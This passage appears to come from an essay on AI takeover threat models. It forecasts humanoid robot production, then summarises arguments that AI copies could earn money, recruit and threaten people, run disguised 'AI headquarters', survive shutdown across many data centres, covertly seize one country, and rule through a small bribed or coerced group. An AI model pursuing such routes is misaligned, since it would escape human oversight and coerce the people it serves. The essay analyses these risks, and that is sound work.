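At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, companies ship about 64,000 humanoids a year. If shipments doubled every six months, they would reach the ceiling after three doublings, in early 2028. Suppliers are already expanding. The Shanghai company EYOU sold 95,000 robot joints in 2025 and expected to ship more than a million in 2026 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*). At 20 to 40 joints per robot, a million would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids. The China head of the parts maker Schaeffler says that his company has begun stamping one kind of reducer instead of machining it, which is faster, but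 that workers still have to fit dozens of bolts to assemble a single joint (Zhang, 2026, *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*).

Reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres, and the factories don't need clean rooms. A shortage might therefore hold up robot production for a few years, but it is unlikely to last for decades.

Factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months in China if money is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to staff them.

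If humanoids became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. On these figures, by the early 2030s AIs could have the millions of bodies Cotra thinks they need, provided the robots lasted for years. The estimates assume human managers and leave out robots that help build robots, so a superintelligence might reach that number sooner.

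### Control before self-sufficiency

An AI that needs people could still rule them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than humans could overpower humanity through sheer numbers. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The superintelligence in the base case can run at most 125 copies.

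These copies could earn money online and use it to recruit people, and they could threaten those who refused. Their human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so an "AI headquarters" would look like an ordinary business. By the time governments understood what it was, it might have enough weapons and supporters to make them hesitate to attack. The AIs might eventually build robots there, but they could start without any, because people would keep mining metal and making chips as long as they were paid.

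Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to take over and that they cooperate. If many of them sided with humans instead, their numbers would matter much less. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems unable to cause humanity to lose control. But the Axios article also cites recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so that judgement may not hold for long.

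Switching off such a system would be harder than in the thought experiment, where a medieval king can cover the AI's one set of solar panels. An AI running in hundreds of data centres, owned by companies that profit from it, could lose many of those centres and keep running.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI needs an independent robot industry only if it wants to rule a world without people. The post describes an AI that secretly takes over one country, builds this industry there in about a year, and then attacks everyone else. That order of events is plausible, but a year is far too short because a single leading fab takes three to five years to build.

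Conquerors rarely have to kill most of the people they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, about one in every 9,000 Dutch people. The Dutch army, which had already lost much of the country, surrendered within a day. The Germans needed the rest of the population alive to run the farms, railways and factories.

People have some power over a ruler who needs their work, because they can refuse to do it. That power is greatest when the ruler depends on tens of millions of people in many countries. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only a few thousand people, it could rely on a small group it had bribed, threatened or convinced, so everyone else would lose that power well before the AI became fully self-sufficient.

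An AI that already controlled a government would also find it easier to become self-sufficient. Heninger's AI has to hide its fabs and power stations from people who might stop it, but an AI in power could build them openly and order people to help.
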